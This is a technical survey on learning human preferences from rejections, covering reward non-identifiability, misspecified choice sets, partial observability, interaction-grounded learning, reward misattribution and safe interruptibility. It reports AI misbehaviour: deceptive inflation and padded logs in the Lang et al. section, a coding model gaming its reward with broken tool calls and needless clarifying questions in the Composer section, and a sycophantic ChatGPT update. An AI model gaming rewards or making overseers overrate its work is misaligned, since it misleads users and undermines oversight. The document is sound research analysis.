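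One model describes a person by a reward function R, which scores actions by how much the person wants them, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. Applying p to R gives the person's policy, π = p(R), which is what the person would do in every situation. The learner is given π in full and tries to recover p and R from it.

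The first result is that every reward function fits every policy. The proof is to choose, for any reward function R and policy π, a planner that ignores R and always outputs π. More observation can't help identify the reward function, because the learner already knows everything the person would do.

The usual remedy for having too many explanations is Occam's razor, which prefers the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the pair. They then construct three absurd pairs that are nearly as simple as any pair can be. Applied to a maintainer who closes every library upgrade, they would be:

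- The maintainer wants nothing at all, and closes upgrades because the planner outputs closures whatever the reward.
- The maintainer wants precisely to perform these closures, and does so perfectly.
- The maintainer wants precisely not to perform them, and reliably does the worst thing by their own standards.

These absurd pairs are simple because they are easy to build from the policy. Applying p to R produces the policy, so any pair that fits, including the simplest, contains it. A few more instructions turn the policy into one of the absurd pairs. In any programming language that can express those instructions briefly, the absurd pairs are therefore at most a small constant longer than the shortest pair that fits.

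The paper also proves that any sensible pair has an opposite of about the same complexity. In the opposite pair, every want is reversed and the planner pursues the opposite of what it receives, so the behaviour stays the same. Similarly, in the choice formula used to train reward models, σ(β·(r(a) − r(b))), flipping the sign of both β and r leaves every probability unchanged. Developers take β to be positive, meaning that people tend to choose what they prefer, but they can't infer this from the choices alone.

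"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" gives three arguments that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, but leaves this as a conjecture. First, a sensible explanation has to contain detailed facts about human bias, such as why an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Second, judgements about what is rational vary between cultures and even within one person. Third, nobody has yet found a simple procedure for separating what people want from the mistakes they make.

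One reply is that these arguments show only that the sensible pair is complicated. It could still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour, since the behaviour did come from a mind with wants and plans. The arguments also seem to rule out using simplicity to find physical laws, since a "law" that lists every event would also explain the physical world. Yet physicists do use simplicity to find better laws than that.

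One reply is that simplicity may work well for predicting people, as it does for predicting physical events, but splitting behaviour into wants and mistakes is a further step that no prediction of behaviour tests. The objection does weaken the conjecture, but it has much less force against the reversed pair, whose near-equal complexity doesn't depend on the conjecture. A double negation in physics would be harmless because the predictions are the same, but a system that inferred the reversed pair and pursued its reward would pursue the opposite of what the person wants.

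Armstrong and Mindermann argue that learners need *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong that observation can't supply. People judge each other's motives all the time and often agree, so they must share some of these assumptions. An appendix gives the example of Alice, who calls with a strong poker hand against Bob. Her call fits two motives that are opposites in that round. She may want his money and think that he probably has the weaker hand, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and have concluded from his confident play that he has the stronger one.

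Looking inside Alice's decision process could settle the question, but only if the observer knew what its parts stood for. Watching her play when she knows Bob's cards would help in practice, but this assumes she plays sensibly towards her goals. The counterfactual tests for the causes of rejection need the same kind of assumption. If a maintainer merges an upgrade unchanged after a freeze, that suggests a constraint caused the earlier rejection only if maintainers generally merge what they want. That assumption is very reasonable, and most practical problems come from assumptions that are easier to get wrong.

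### Options the person never had

A learner can have a sound model of how people choose and still be wrong about which options they considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy wrapping without noticing a cheaper, fuller packet in the same shop. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both will infer that the shopper prefers flashy wrapping, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

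The release freeze has the same structure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a learner thinks an upgrade is equally likely to be worth 2 or −2 to the maintainer, and that closing it is worth 0. With β = 1, a maintainer who was free to merge would close a good upgrade with probability 0.12 and a bad one with probability 0.88. One closure therefore raises the learner's confidence that the upgrade is bad from 50% to 88%, and three closures of the same upgrade raise it to 99.8%. If the project was frozen throughout, the learner's confidence should have stayed at 50%, so the additional closures only increased its error. A learner that had assumed a 50% chance of a freeze would be 63% confident after the first closure.

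Freedman and colleagues tested how much such mistakes matter in four small simulated worlds, where a traveller crosses a grid with patches of lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best route available to them, and a robot inferred what the person cared about but assumed a different set of available routes. The table gives the robot's *regret*, the reward it lost compared with a robot that knew the true set. A negative figure means the mistake happened to help.

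| Was the best route open to the person? | Routes the robot assumed | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Only some of the real ones | 0.04 |
| Yes | All the real ones and some extra | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some real ones missing, some extra | −0.001 |
| No | All the real ones and some extra | 0.228 |
| No | Some real ones missing, some extra | 2.059 |

Median regret was zero in every row, so most mistakes did no harm. The large mean in the last row came from a few of the 24 runs, the worst of which had a regret of 24.7. In those runs, the person had only bad routes to choose from and picked the least bad one. That route was the worst in the set the robot imagined, so the robot concluded that the person preferred long routes through lava.

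Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few. If the assumed set includes everything the person could have done, their choice will usually be better than at least one other option in it, which keeps the learner from inferring the exact opposite of the truth. But this works only if the person had at least two options. A maintainer who could only close the proposal had one, and it may well be the worst in the learner's larger set. For hard constraints, it seems better to record the facts that determined what the person could do, such as who had permission to merge and when the freeze began.

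If a person does something the learner thought impossible, the learner can tell that its model is wrong and fall back on cautious behaviour. It gets no such warning when it wrongly assumes that the person had an option.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

The person may also have had every option but not seen what they were judging. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies evaluators who read a log of an agent's work without seeing the work itself. In its model, the evaluator forms a belief about what probably happened and prefers the log with the higher expected value under that belief. Standard training ignores this step and treats the verdict as a judgement of what actually happened.

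In one of their examples, an agent has to install NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. By default, a successful installation leaves nothing in the log. The agent can turn on detailed logging, which proves that the installation worked but produces pages of text that the evaluator would rather not read. Suppose, with invented values, that a quiet success is worth 5, a success with a long log 4, and no installation 0. An evaluator who sees an empty log and thinks there is only a 10% chance that the agent installed NumPy will value that result at 0.5, and so will prefer the long log even when the quiet installation succeeded and was the better result.

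This is close to a wrongful rejection of good work. The evaluator is missing a fact, and the agent learns to pad its logs. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*, meaning that the agent accepts a real loss in performance so that people will stop underrating it.

An evaluator who is too trusting creates the opposite problem. If the evaluator takes an empty log to mean a 90% chance of success, the agent does better by skipping the installation, because a real attempt might fail and leave an error message. Lang and colleagues call it *deceptive inflation* when an agent gets better verdicts by making people overrate its work. They prove that if standard training produces a suboptimal policy, that policy must show at least one of these two faults. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log, and that the policy that looks best is not actually the best one.

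Knowing exactly what the evaluator believes would help, but it would not always be enough. In another example, the agent installs graphics software and can suppress error messages. A successful installation looks the same to the evaluator whether or not the agent suppressed them, so the evaluator's choices reveal only an average value for the two cases. A learner could assign an enormous value to success with hidden errors and a correspondingly low value to success without them, and still fit every choice. The paper proves that this kind of ambiguity remains even with unlimited comparisons, unless the structure of the task rules it out.

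The researchers tried both approaches with simulated evaluators in four settings. Standard training missed the best policy in all four. Training that took the evaluator's beliefs into account found it in three, though the researchers put one of those successes down to luck because the feedback had left the answer open. They had also given the learner the evaluator's exact beliefs, which nobody would have for a real maintainer, and those beliefs differ from person to person. It may be more practical to show evaluators the full record for a sample of cases, or to let them ask about what they can't see. (Pooling ratings from different people creates the reverse difficulty, where the learner lacks context that the raters have.)

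### Working out what a signal means

The methods so far assume that the learner knows which signals express approval. In *interaction-grounded learning*, the learner tries to discover this. In *Interaction-Grounded Learning*, Xie, Langford and colleagues (2021) had in mind devices such as a smart speaker whose owner shows pleasure or annoyance in their own way. In each round the learner sees a context x, takes an action a and receives a signal y. It never sees the reward r, which is 1 if the action was good and 0 if it wasn't.

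The learner trains a policy π, which chooses actions, together with a *decoder* ψ, which turns a signal into a guess about the reward. It looks for the pair whose decoded reward most exceeds that of a policy known to be bad, such as acting at random. If V is a policy's true average reward and E means an average, this difference equals

(V(π) − V(π_bad)) × (E[ψ(y) | r = 1] − E[ψ(y) | r = 0])

The first bracket measures how much better the policy is than random behaviour, and the second measures how well the decoder separates good signals from bad ones. The expression splits this way only under *conditional independence*, which means that once the reward is fixed, neither the context nor the action affects the signal. A decoder's mistakes then affect all policies alike. Even a poor decoder correctly ranks the policies that beat random behaviour, as long as it scores good signals higher on average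 than bad ones.

The reversal problem returns here because two negative brackets also give a positive product, so a terrible policy with a backwards decoder can look like a success. To rule this out, Xie and colleagues require random behaviour to be bad enough. With ten actions, one of them right, the true solution can score up to 0.9 and the reversed one at most 0.1. With two actions the requirement is never met, so an agent that only decides whether to propose an upgrade could not use this method to learn what a closure means.

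In a test on handwritten digits, the learner had to name a digit and received a picture of a one if it was right or a zero if it was wrong, without knowing what either picture meant. It reached 82% accuracy, compared with 86% for a learner that saw the reward directly. The paper shows that sorting the signals into groups does not work in general, though it would have been enough in this test, because different tasks can produce exactly the same mix of signals with different meanings. Only the connection between signals and actions distinguishes these tasks.

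The independence assumption is strong, and later work relaxes it in several ways:

- The signal may depend on the action. Xie, Saran and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback*, consider a computer that guesses a number someone is thinking of and reads their brain activity. The activity reflects both the number on the screen and whether it was right. They show that the original method can fail in such cases, and give one that needs the signal to be independent only of the context, once the action and the reward are known.
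- The signal may depend on the person. *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (2022) lets people express themselves differently, provided that each person reacts to all content in the same way. The learner tries to guess its own action from the context and the signal. Since the signal depends on the action only through the reward, any success at guessing must come from the reward. Microsoft Research's *Inferring rewards through interaction* reports that the method beat a hand-designed reward in Windows Spotlight, an image recommendation product. It also needs good outcomes to be rare under random behaviour, and some examples that are known to be bad. *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (2024) supplied the first performance guarantees for this setting.
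- The signal may come only after several steps. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback*, extend the personalised method to longer interactions such as conversations. They assume that the person reacts to the final result and not to how the system got there.

Hu, Farnia and Leung (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Approach to Interaction-Grounded Learning*, keep the original assumption but train the decoder towards satisfying it, and report better results than the earlier method. Some assumption is unavoidable, because if the signal merely repeats the context and the action, the learner gains nothing from it and cannot distinguish between two worlds with opposite rewards.

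Rejections are harder to interpret when a constraint affects some actions more than others. Let r be 1 when the maintainer would want the change if no constraint applied. A freeze that hits proposals at random makes closures less informative about r but preserves the independence assumption, because it affects every action alike. A shortage of reviewing time violates that assumption, because the maintainer closes large correct patches more often than small ones. The original method would then tend to treat size itself as bad. The version that allows signals to depend on actions could in principle handle this, but for each kind of action it needs a separate benchmark, meaning a way of behaving whose results are known in advance to be mostly good or mostly bad.

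A total freeze causes a different failure, because every proposal gets the same response. Zhang and colleagues allow for situations where all actions lead to identical feedback, but they show that the designer must then supply the value of being in that situation, because interaction cannot reveal it. Their assumption about final results would also fail for a maintainer who rejects a good patch because an AI wrote it, or because the agent edited unrelated files and then restored them.

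Even when the assumptions hold, the hidden reward has only two values, or three in the personalised version, which adds indifference. The method might show that one maintainer's silent closures usually mean dissatisfaction and another's are mostly housekeeping, but not whether the dissatisfied maintainer had found an error, lacked a fact or preferred the old library.

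## Reward misattribution, or blaming the wrong feature of an output

*Reward misattribution* means crediting or blaming a feature that did not cause the person's verdict. Even when a developer knows that a person rejected an answer for being wrong, the update can also penalize the answer's many other features, because the training signal applies to all of them.

### A two-feature example

Imagine a reward model that registers only two things about an answer, whether it is wrong and whether it is long:

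r = a × wrong + b × long

Each feature is 1 if the answer has it and 0 if not, and the weights a and b start at zero. A person rejects an answer that is both wrong and long in favour of one that is neither.

Both answers score 0, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives the person's choice a probability of σ(0) = 0.5. A training step then changes each weight by

step size × (1 − probability of the choice) × (feature in the preferred answer − feature in the rejected answer)

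With a step size of 1, each weight changes by 1 × 0.5 × (0 − 1) = −0.5. A short wrong answer and a long correct one now both score −0.5.

More pairs of the same kind only move the two weights together, because only their sum affects the probability. Suppose the person next prefers a short correct answer to a short wrong one. These score 0 and −0.5, so the choice has a probability of σ(0.5), about 0.62, and the step lowers a by 0.38. b doesn't change because neither answer is long. The weights are now −0.88 for wrong and −0.5 for long, so the long correct answer scores higher than the short wrong one.

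After this second pair, most of the blame falls on the error, but length keeps the blame it already had. To remove that, the developer needs a pair in which one answer is long and the other contains the error. If the human had chosen a long correct answer over a short wrong one in the second pair, the two answers would have started with equal scores, and the step would have moved a to −1 and b back to 0.

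The even split in the first step came from coding both features as 0 or 1. Suppose b applied to each hundred words, and the rejected answer was 400 words longer. The same step would give −0.5 to the error and −2 to each hundred words, so length would account for 8 of the 8.5 points between the answers, and in general a feature that varies a lot can get nearly all the blame. Real reward models are neural networks that form their own features, and nobody can read off their weights like this, but the same ambiguity arises whenever two features occur together.

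The first pair also doesn't show that the error caused the rejection, because someone reading on a phone who only wanted a shorter answer would have left the same record.

### Early evidence from simulated robots

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) is the first systematic study of this problem in rewards learned from preferences. In its three simulated tasks, a robot arm had to reach a target, feed a person with a spoon, or scratch an itch on a person's arm. The researchers used a known reward function to generate 52,326 comparisons between robot runs. They trained a small neural network to predict these comparisons, then trained a robot to maximise the network's scores.

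| Task | Network's accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The network scored the failing robots above the successful ones, so the problem was the learned reward, not the robots' training. The reaching robot folded its arm and spun. Speed was slightly correlated with high reward in the original runs, and spinning produced speeds far outside the range of those runs. The feeding robot moved its spoon towards the person's head and even behind it. Most runs had approached the mouth from the front, so the network had learned to reward a smaller signed distance to the mouth, which becomes negative and keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth.

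The accuracy test missed these faults because its comparisons came from the same kind of runs as the training comparisons. Similarly, a reward model that penalizes length instead of errors will pass any test in which the wrong answers are also the long ones.

Tien and colleagues then varied the conditions:

- Irrelevant features. Hiding the joint angles and speeds from the network greatly improved reaching. It did not help with feeding, where the misleading feature was one that really mattered.
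- Noisy preferences. Random and systematic mistakes in the comparisons made the robots much worse while test accuracy stayed high. Networks with 99.5% accuracy on held-out comparisons led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5% that had seen less data.
- Hidden causes. When the network could not observe the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled what was on it, and success fell from 97% to 4%. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food.

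The last result most closely resembles the case of missing context. The robot could do the task without the hidden information, but the network needed that information to learn what the preferences were based on. Without it, the network gave too much weight to the features it could observe. A reward model that lacks the fact about the customer's old server has the same problem.

These were small networks with synthetic preferences, so their failure rates are weak evidence about today's language models. But the gap between test accuracy and behaviour has also appeared in work on language.

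### What preference data and reward models favour

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) looks for features that predict people's choices in seven preference datasets, without specifying them in advance. The method turns each answer into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then subtracts one answer's list from the other's. A *sparse autoencoder*, a network that redescribes data using only a few features at a time, expresses each difference with about 4 of 32 learned features. A language model describes the features in words, and a regression estimates how much each one changes an answer's chance of being preferred, controlling for length. Predictions from these features achieved 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing.

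In the Community Alignment dataset, emphasising sustainability lowered an answer's chance of being chosen by 34 percentage points. Three quarters of the people choosing identified as politically centrist or left-wing, so dislike of environmentalism is an unlikely explanation. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, sustainability seemed irrelevant to the questions. A reward model trained on this data could learn to penalise sustainability everywhere, even when a user asks about it.

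Another of their findings resembles this one but probably doesn't involve misattribution. On LMArena, a public site where visitors choose between two chatbots' answers, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 points, often when the other answer was toxic. The researchers reversed up to 1,000 of these votes and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on a benchmark's safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, and its other scores held up. But the voters probably did object to the refusals, so reversing their votes overrules people whose values the developers reject. That may be right, but it needs a different justification from correcting a misattribution.

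The method finds correlations, and Movva and colleagues say they cannot be sure the features caused the choices. They compared the features with explanations some annotators had written, and 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one active feature, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features.

An experiment can get closer to causes by changing one feature and holding the rest constant. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to make answers longer, more list-like, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer. The model also rewrote the unmodified versions, so any side effects of rewriting would appear on both sides. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. Four reward models' choices differed from the human majority's on an average of 39.4% of the pairs. The added features had a slight negative correlation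 with people's choices (−0.12) and a moderate positive one with a reward model's choices (+0.36).

The training data may partly explain this. When only one of two answers there contained jargon, people had chosen the one with jargon 54.4% of the time. That imbalance is small and may have had nothing to do with jargon, but the reward models went on to disagree with people on more than half of the jargon pairs. A strong preference for a style is a bias only if people don't share it. The reward models strongly preferred lists, for example, but so did the people who judged the test pairs, and disagreement was lowest for lists.

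Developers' attempts to correct a bias can also reverse it. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics questions, each with a wrong answer, a concise correct answer (171 words) and a padded correct answer (about 477 words). An older model did no better than chance at scoring concise correct answers above wrong ones, but it gave padded correct answers high scores. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, penalised correct answers for being long. All five also scored confident wrong answers above hedged wrong ones, and adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers cut accuracy by 22.6% on average.

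### Training on pairs that separate the features

The obvious remedy is to add training pairs like the second one in the two-feature example. Bharadwaj and colleagues took existing pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, rewrote the rejected answer to add it, and trained the reward models to prefer the originally preferred answer. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length, and it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery.

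The researchers attribute the increases to overcorrection, an explanation the design makes likely. People had already rejected the answer before the rewrite added jargon, so the rewritten answer is worse than its rival for two reasons. As in the first pair of the two-feature example, both features get the blame. Training on such pairs can cancel an existing taste for jargon, but it creates a distaste where no such taste exists.

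Labeling a pair as a tie avoids this. Suppose the weight on length is −0.5, and the developer adds two correct answers, one long and one short, labeled "equally good". Training on a tie pulls the two scores together, so one step moves the weight to −0.38, and further steps bring it closer to 0 without passing it.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model on two kinds of answer pairs. In the first kind, the answers differ in one quality that matters for the question, such as accuracy or relevance. A language model lists these qualities and rewrites an answer to make it better or worse on one of them. The second kind are ties, made by attaching two answers to an unrelated question. Neither answer is useful there, so the reward model should score them equally, and surface differences between them should stop affecting the score.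 Developers don't need to know beforehand which surface features cause trouble.

Their best model scored 87.8% on a standard test of whether reward models rank the better answer first, compared with 82.5% for an earlier method of the same family and 81.2% for ordinary training. Most of the gain came from safety and reasoning questions. Some versions did slightly worse than the earlier method on ordinary and difficult chat questions. When the test answers were reworded without changing their meaning, accuracy still dropped by about a fifth, which was only slightly less than the earlier method's drop.

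The method also takes its list of relevant qualities from a language model, which guesses what makes an answer good in general without access to a particular person's objections. If a maintainer rejects a patch for being too large to review, and the list contains correctness and clarity but not size, the training will treat the maintainer's reason as noise.

Ties cost money to produce, so developers may want to choose them carefully. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) picks ties from a fixed pool by how much each should reduce the model's reliance on irrelevant features. It builds on Moya and colleagues' result that training on ties reduces this reliance overall.

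Other fixes change the reward model after training. Fein and colleagues averaged a model's internal activity on long answers and on short ones, and took the difference between the averages as the direction that represents length. Subtracting the part of the activity that lies along this direction made the scores depend less on length, and similar subtractions reduced the effects of hedging and answer order. The method mostly failed for flattery and for a preference for the style of particular language models, neither of which reduced to one direction.

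Removing one bias may strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model against a reward model, subtracting a penalty for length. With the strongest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (word fragments). But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Runs without the penalty showed neither change. A plausible reason is that hedging makes answers longer, so the penalty added to reward models' existing bias against it.

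Multiple-choice accuracy did not change, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice questions would have reported a success. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a bias that has been removed from one that has shifted to another feature. This holds even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer, because the trained model will produce answers unlike those in the set. None of the 30 published fixes they surveyed included enough evidence to tell which had happened. They recommend using the repaired reward model to train a model or to select answers, and then measuring confidence and flattery as well as length and correctness. These checks would still miss a bias toward any feature nobody thought to measure.

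### Marking the faulty part

A developer can ask the person which feature caused a rejection instead of inferring it. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators highlighted the passages they liked or disliked in long answers and ticked reasons for each. The language model that wrote the answer then revised the disliked passages one at a time, from left to right. Consecutive versions form training pairs that differ mainly in one marked passage, so few other features could be mistaken for the cause of the rejection.

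The annotators marked 1,303 disliked passages in 277 answers. Marking and ranking a pair of answers took 455 seconds, only 9% longer than the 419 seconds for ranking alone, because most of the time went on reading. Human judges then compared models trained in different ways, and the researchers turned the results into Elo ratings, the system used for chess players:

| Training pairs | Elo rating |
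|---|---|
| Two ordinary answers, ranked by a person | 1465 |
| Original answer and a version with the first disliked passage revised | 1525 |
| Original answer and a version with all disliked passages revised | 1612 |
| Each version and the next | 1634 |

The model showed most of the improvement when it learned from complete revisions, which change several passages at once. Splitting the revisions into single steps added a gain so small that it could be due to chance. The experiment is therefore better evidence for asking people where the faults are than for isolating each fault, and some of the gain may come from having better answers to learn from.

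The method has other problems. One common training algorithm sometimes failed badly on pairs that were so alike. Annotators agreed moderately on which answer was better but hardly at all on which exact passages to mark, though nobody had asked them to mark every fault. An unmarked passage therefore doesn't mean they approved of it. Having a language model mark the passages, as *Text2Grad* (2025) does, saves annotators' time, but the marks are then another inference about what people would object to.

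Long agent runs make the same problem worse, because one verdict may cover hundreds of actions. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes how Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, handles this when training its own coding model. If the model calls a tool that does not exist, gets an error, and still finishes the job, the mistake barely affects the final reward. Cursor therefore inserts a hint at that point in the record, such as a list of the available tools, and sees how it changes the probabilities of the model's next words. It then trains the model to produce those probabilities without the hint, for that turn only. A person or program still has to find the faulty turn and know what would have been better. The post does not report how much this technique contributed by itself.

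Some rejected outputs have no faulty part to mark. In the half-finished library upgrade, the fault is a call in a file that the agent never changed, so a reviewer who can highlight only changed lines can't mark it. When the reason for a rejection is a release freeze, no line is at fault. If the form still requires the reviewer to highlight something, it will cause the misattribution it was meant to prevent.

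### Three deployed systems

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that its changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery, and that the ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

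It's unclear whether this was misattribution. It was if users approved of answers for being helpful and training reinforced agreeableness because the same answers happened to be agreeable. But users may have approved of the answers because they were agreeable, in which case training reinforced the right feature and the mistake was to treat approval as the goal. OpenAI's account doesn't show which happened. It also doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from the effects of other changes in the update, which altered how the model used memory and newer data.

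The case is better evidence about testing. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it, but a trial that measures approval will not catch a fault that users approve of. Some expert testers said the behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway, which it later called the wrong decision.

In a second, better documented case, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, and later models used it even more. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to "Nerdy", one of several personalities that users could choose. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so goblins were nearly 80 times as frequent per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's output. A reward signal meant to encourage a playful style favoured answers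 with "goblin" or "gremlin" over other answers to the same problem in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, mentions of the creatures increased at nearly the same relative rate without those instructions. OpenAI suggests that the reward made goblins more common in the model's outputs, and that some of those outputs then became examples for later training, creating a loop. Many examples in GPT-5.5's training data contained goblins, and the model mentioned them more than its predecessor did, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality. GPT-5.5 was already in training by the time OpenAI had found the cause, removed the reward and filtered the data, so the company added an instruction to its coding product to limit mentions of goblins.

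The goblin case is clear evidence that a reward can credit an incidental feature, and good evidence that the effect can spread beyond the situations in which the reward applied, a mild example of the broad effects that narrow training can have. The evidence for the spread rests on parallel trends, as OpenAI did not report training a comparison model without the Nerdy reward. The case also involved a reward rather than a rejection. A penalty changes the weights by the same arithmetic, so blame could presumably spread too, but it is much harder to notice that a model has stopped doing something than that it has started mentioning goblins.

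*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions to its work, including rejections, with a new version as often as every five hours. In a comparison with real users, people kept the model's code edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. But the model also learned two ways to avoid bad marks without doing better work.

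The first arose because Cursor had discarded any example in which Composer called a tool incorrectly, so Composer could avoid a penalty by making a broken call on a task it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

The second came from clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits that Composer made, and a question contains no edit to reject. Suppose, for example, that an accepted edit scores 1, a rejected one −1 and a question 0. Asking then has a higher expected reward than editing whenever the chance of acceptance is below one half, whether or not the request was unclear. Composer began to put off risky edits by asking questions, and its rate of editing fell steeply until Cursor changed the reward. The chat product in *CharacterFlywheel* had the opposite problem, because its ratings led the reward models to undervalue clarifying questions.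 In both systems, the score depended on when people had a chance to react as well as on how useful the question was.

Jackson and colleagues argue that this kind of cheating is harder to sustain with real users than on simulated tasks, because people trying to get work done will not put up with it. That holds only to the extent that the reward captures what users want, which it did not in the second case. Cursor noticed the problem by monitoring how often Composer edited code, a number that was not part of any user's feedback.

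## Obeying a rejection without learning from it

Even when nobody can say why a person rejected an output, the system has to decide whether to comply and whether to change what it believes about people's goals. If a maintainer closes an agent's upgrade pull request during a release freeze, the agent should leave it closed, but it has no reason to think worse of upgrades. A maintainer who merges an upgrade and adds "next time, split this into two" wants the agent to change how it submits future upgrades, without stopping this one.

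### Interruptions that carry no lesson

*Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, describes a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. Half the time it rains, and someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it gets no reward for that trip. Ignoring the time each job takes, the average reward for a trip outside is therefore 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors, which the operator never meant to teach it.

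Their solution treats an interruption as a temporary takeover of the robot's behaviour, not as a feature of the world that the robot should plan around. An agent is *safely interruptible* if it eventually acts as though nobody will interrupt it again, however often people have done so before. Some standard learning algorithms already have this property. Q-learning values an action by its reward plus the value of the best next action, even if an operator then forces a different one. Its close relative Sarsa uses the action actually taken next, so forced actions distort its estimates, though a simple modification fixes this. The proofs also require that interruptions leave the agent enough chances to explore.

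The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's post *New paper: "Safely interruptible agents"* (2016) distinguishes safe interruptibility from earlier work on agents that are indifferent to changes in their goals. An agent that tolerates interruptions to its daily work could still resist a developer who wants to change its goals.

Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers have already given the agent the right reward. If so, the agent can learn nothing about the task from an interruption, but it can learn from a rejection caused by model error. An agent that never learned from rejections would keep fixing two calls out of three, so a developer needs some way to decide how much each rejection should count.

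### Situational confidence

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) develops such a method for a robot arm. Suppose the arm is carrying a cup at an angle, and a person pushes the arm to turn the cup upright. The robot represents only one thing that people might care about, the cup's distance from the table. The push also changes that distance, so a standard learner infers that the person wanted the cup closer to the table (or further away) and changes its route. Tracking uncertainty doesn't solve this, because all of the robot's hypotheses are about distance from the table.

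The robot therefore also estimates its *situational confidence*, which is how well any hypothesis it holds explains the person's input. The method starts from the same choice formula as reward models, with costs in place of scores:

P(u | θ, β) ∝ exp(−β · (θ·Φ + λ‖u‖²))

Here u is the push and ‖u‖² is its squared strength. Φ measures the features of the resulting path, which in this example is the distance from the table added up along the path. θ is the weight the person puts on that feature, and λ is how much they dislike effort. A person who follows this formula tends to choose pushes that produce a good path without much work.

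β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. When β is 0, a push gives no information about θ. Most earlier methods fix β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues estimate it. If the estimate is low for every θ, the person looks random under every hypothesis the robot has, probably because the person wants something the robot doesn't represent.

Estimating β and θ together would take too long while someone is holding the arm, so the robot uses an approximation:

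1. It works out the path that the push leads to, and how much that path changes the features it knows about.
2. It finds u*, the gentlest push that would have changed those features by the same amount.
3. It estimates β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)), where k is the number of dimensions of a push. This is the β that makes the observed push most probable.
4. It uses this estimate to judge a variable E, which is 1 if some known feature can explain the push and 0 if none can. The link between β and E comes from recorded pushes whose purpose the researchers knew.
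5. It updates the weight by θ' = θ − α·w·(feature change), where α is the step size and w is the probability that the push is explained.

Suppose k is 7 and λ is 1 (both numbers are invented). Someone who wants the cup lower pushes almost straight down, with a squared strength of 10 when 9 would have been enough. The estimate is 7 / (2 × 1), or 3.5. Someone else uses the same strength to turn the cup, which lowers it slightly, but a push of squared strength 1 would have lowered it just as much. The estimate is then 7 / (2 × 9), or about 0.39. Most of the second person's effort did nothing to lower the cup, so lowering it probably wasn't the goal. The absolute values mean little because they depend on λ, so the robot needs recorded pushes for comparison.

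For the last step, suppose α = 0.5 and the feature change is 0.8. The weight moves by 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.38 if w is 0.95, and by 0.04 if w is 0.1. A standard learner in effect sets w to 1 for every push, so it moves the weight by 0.40 in both cases.

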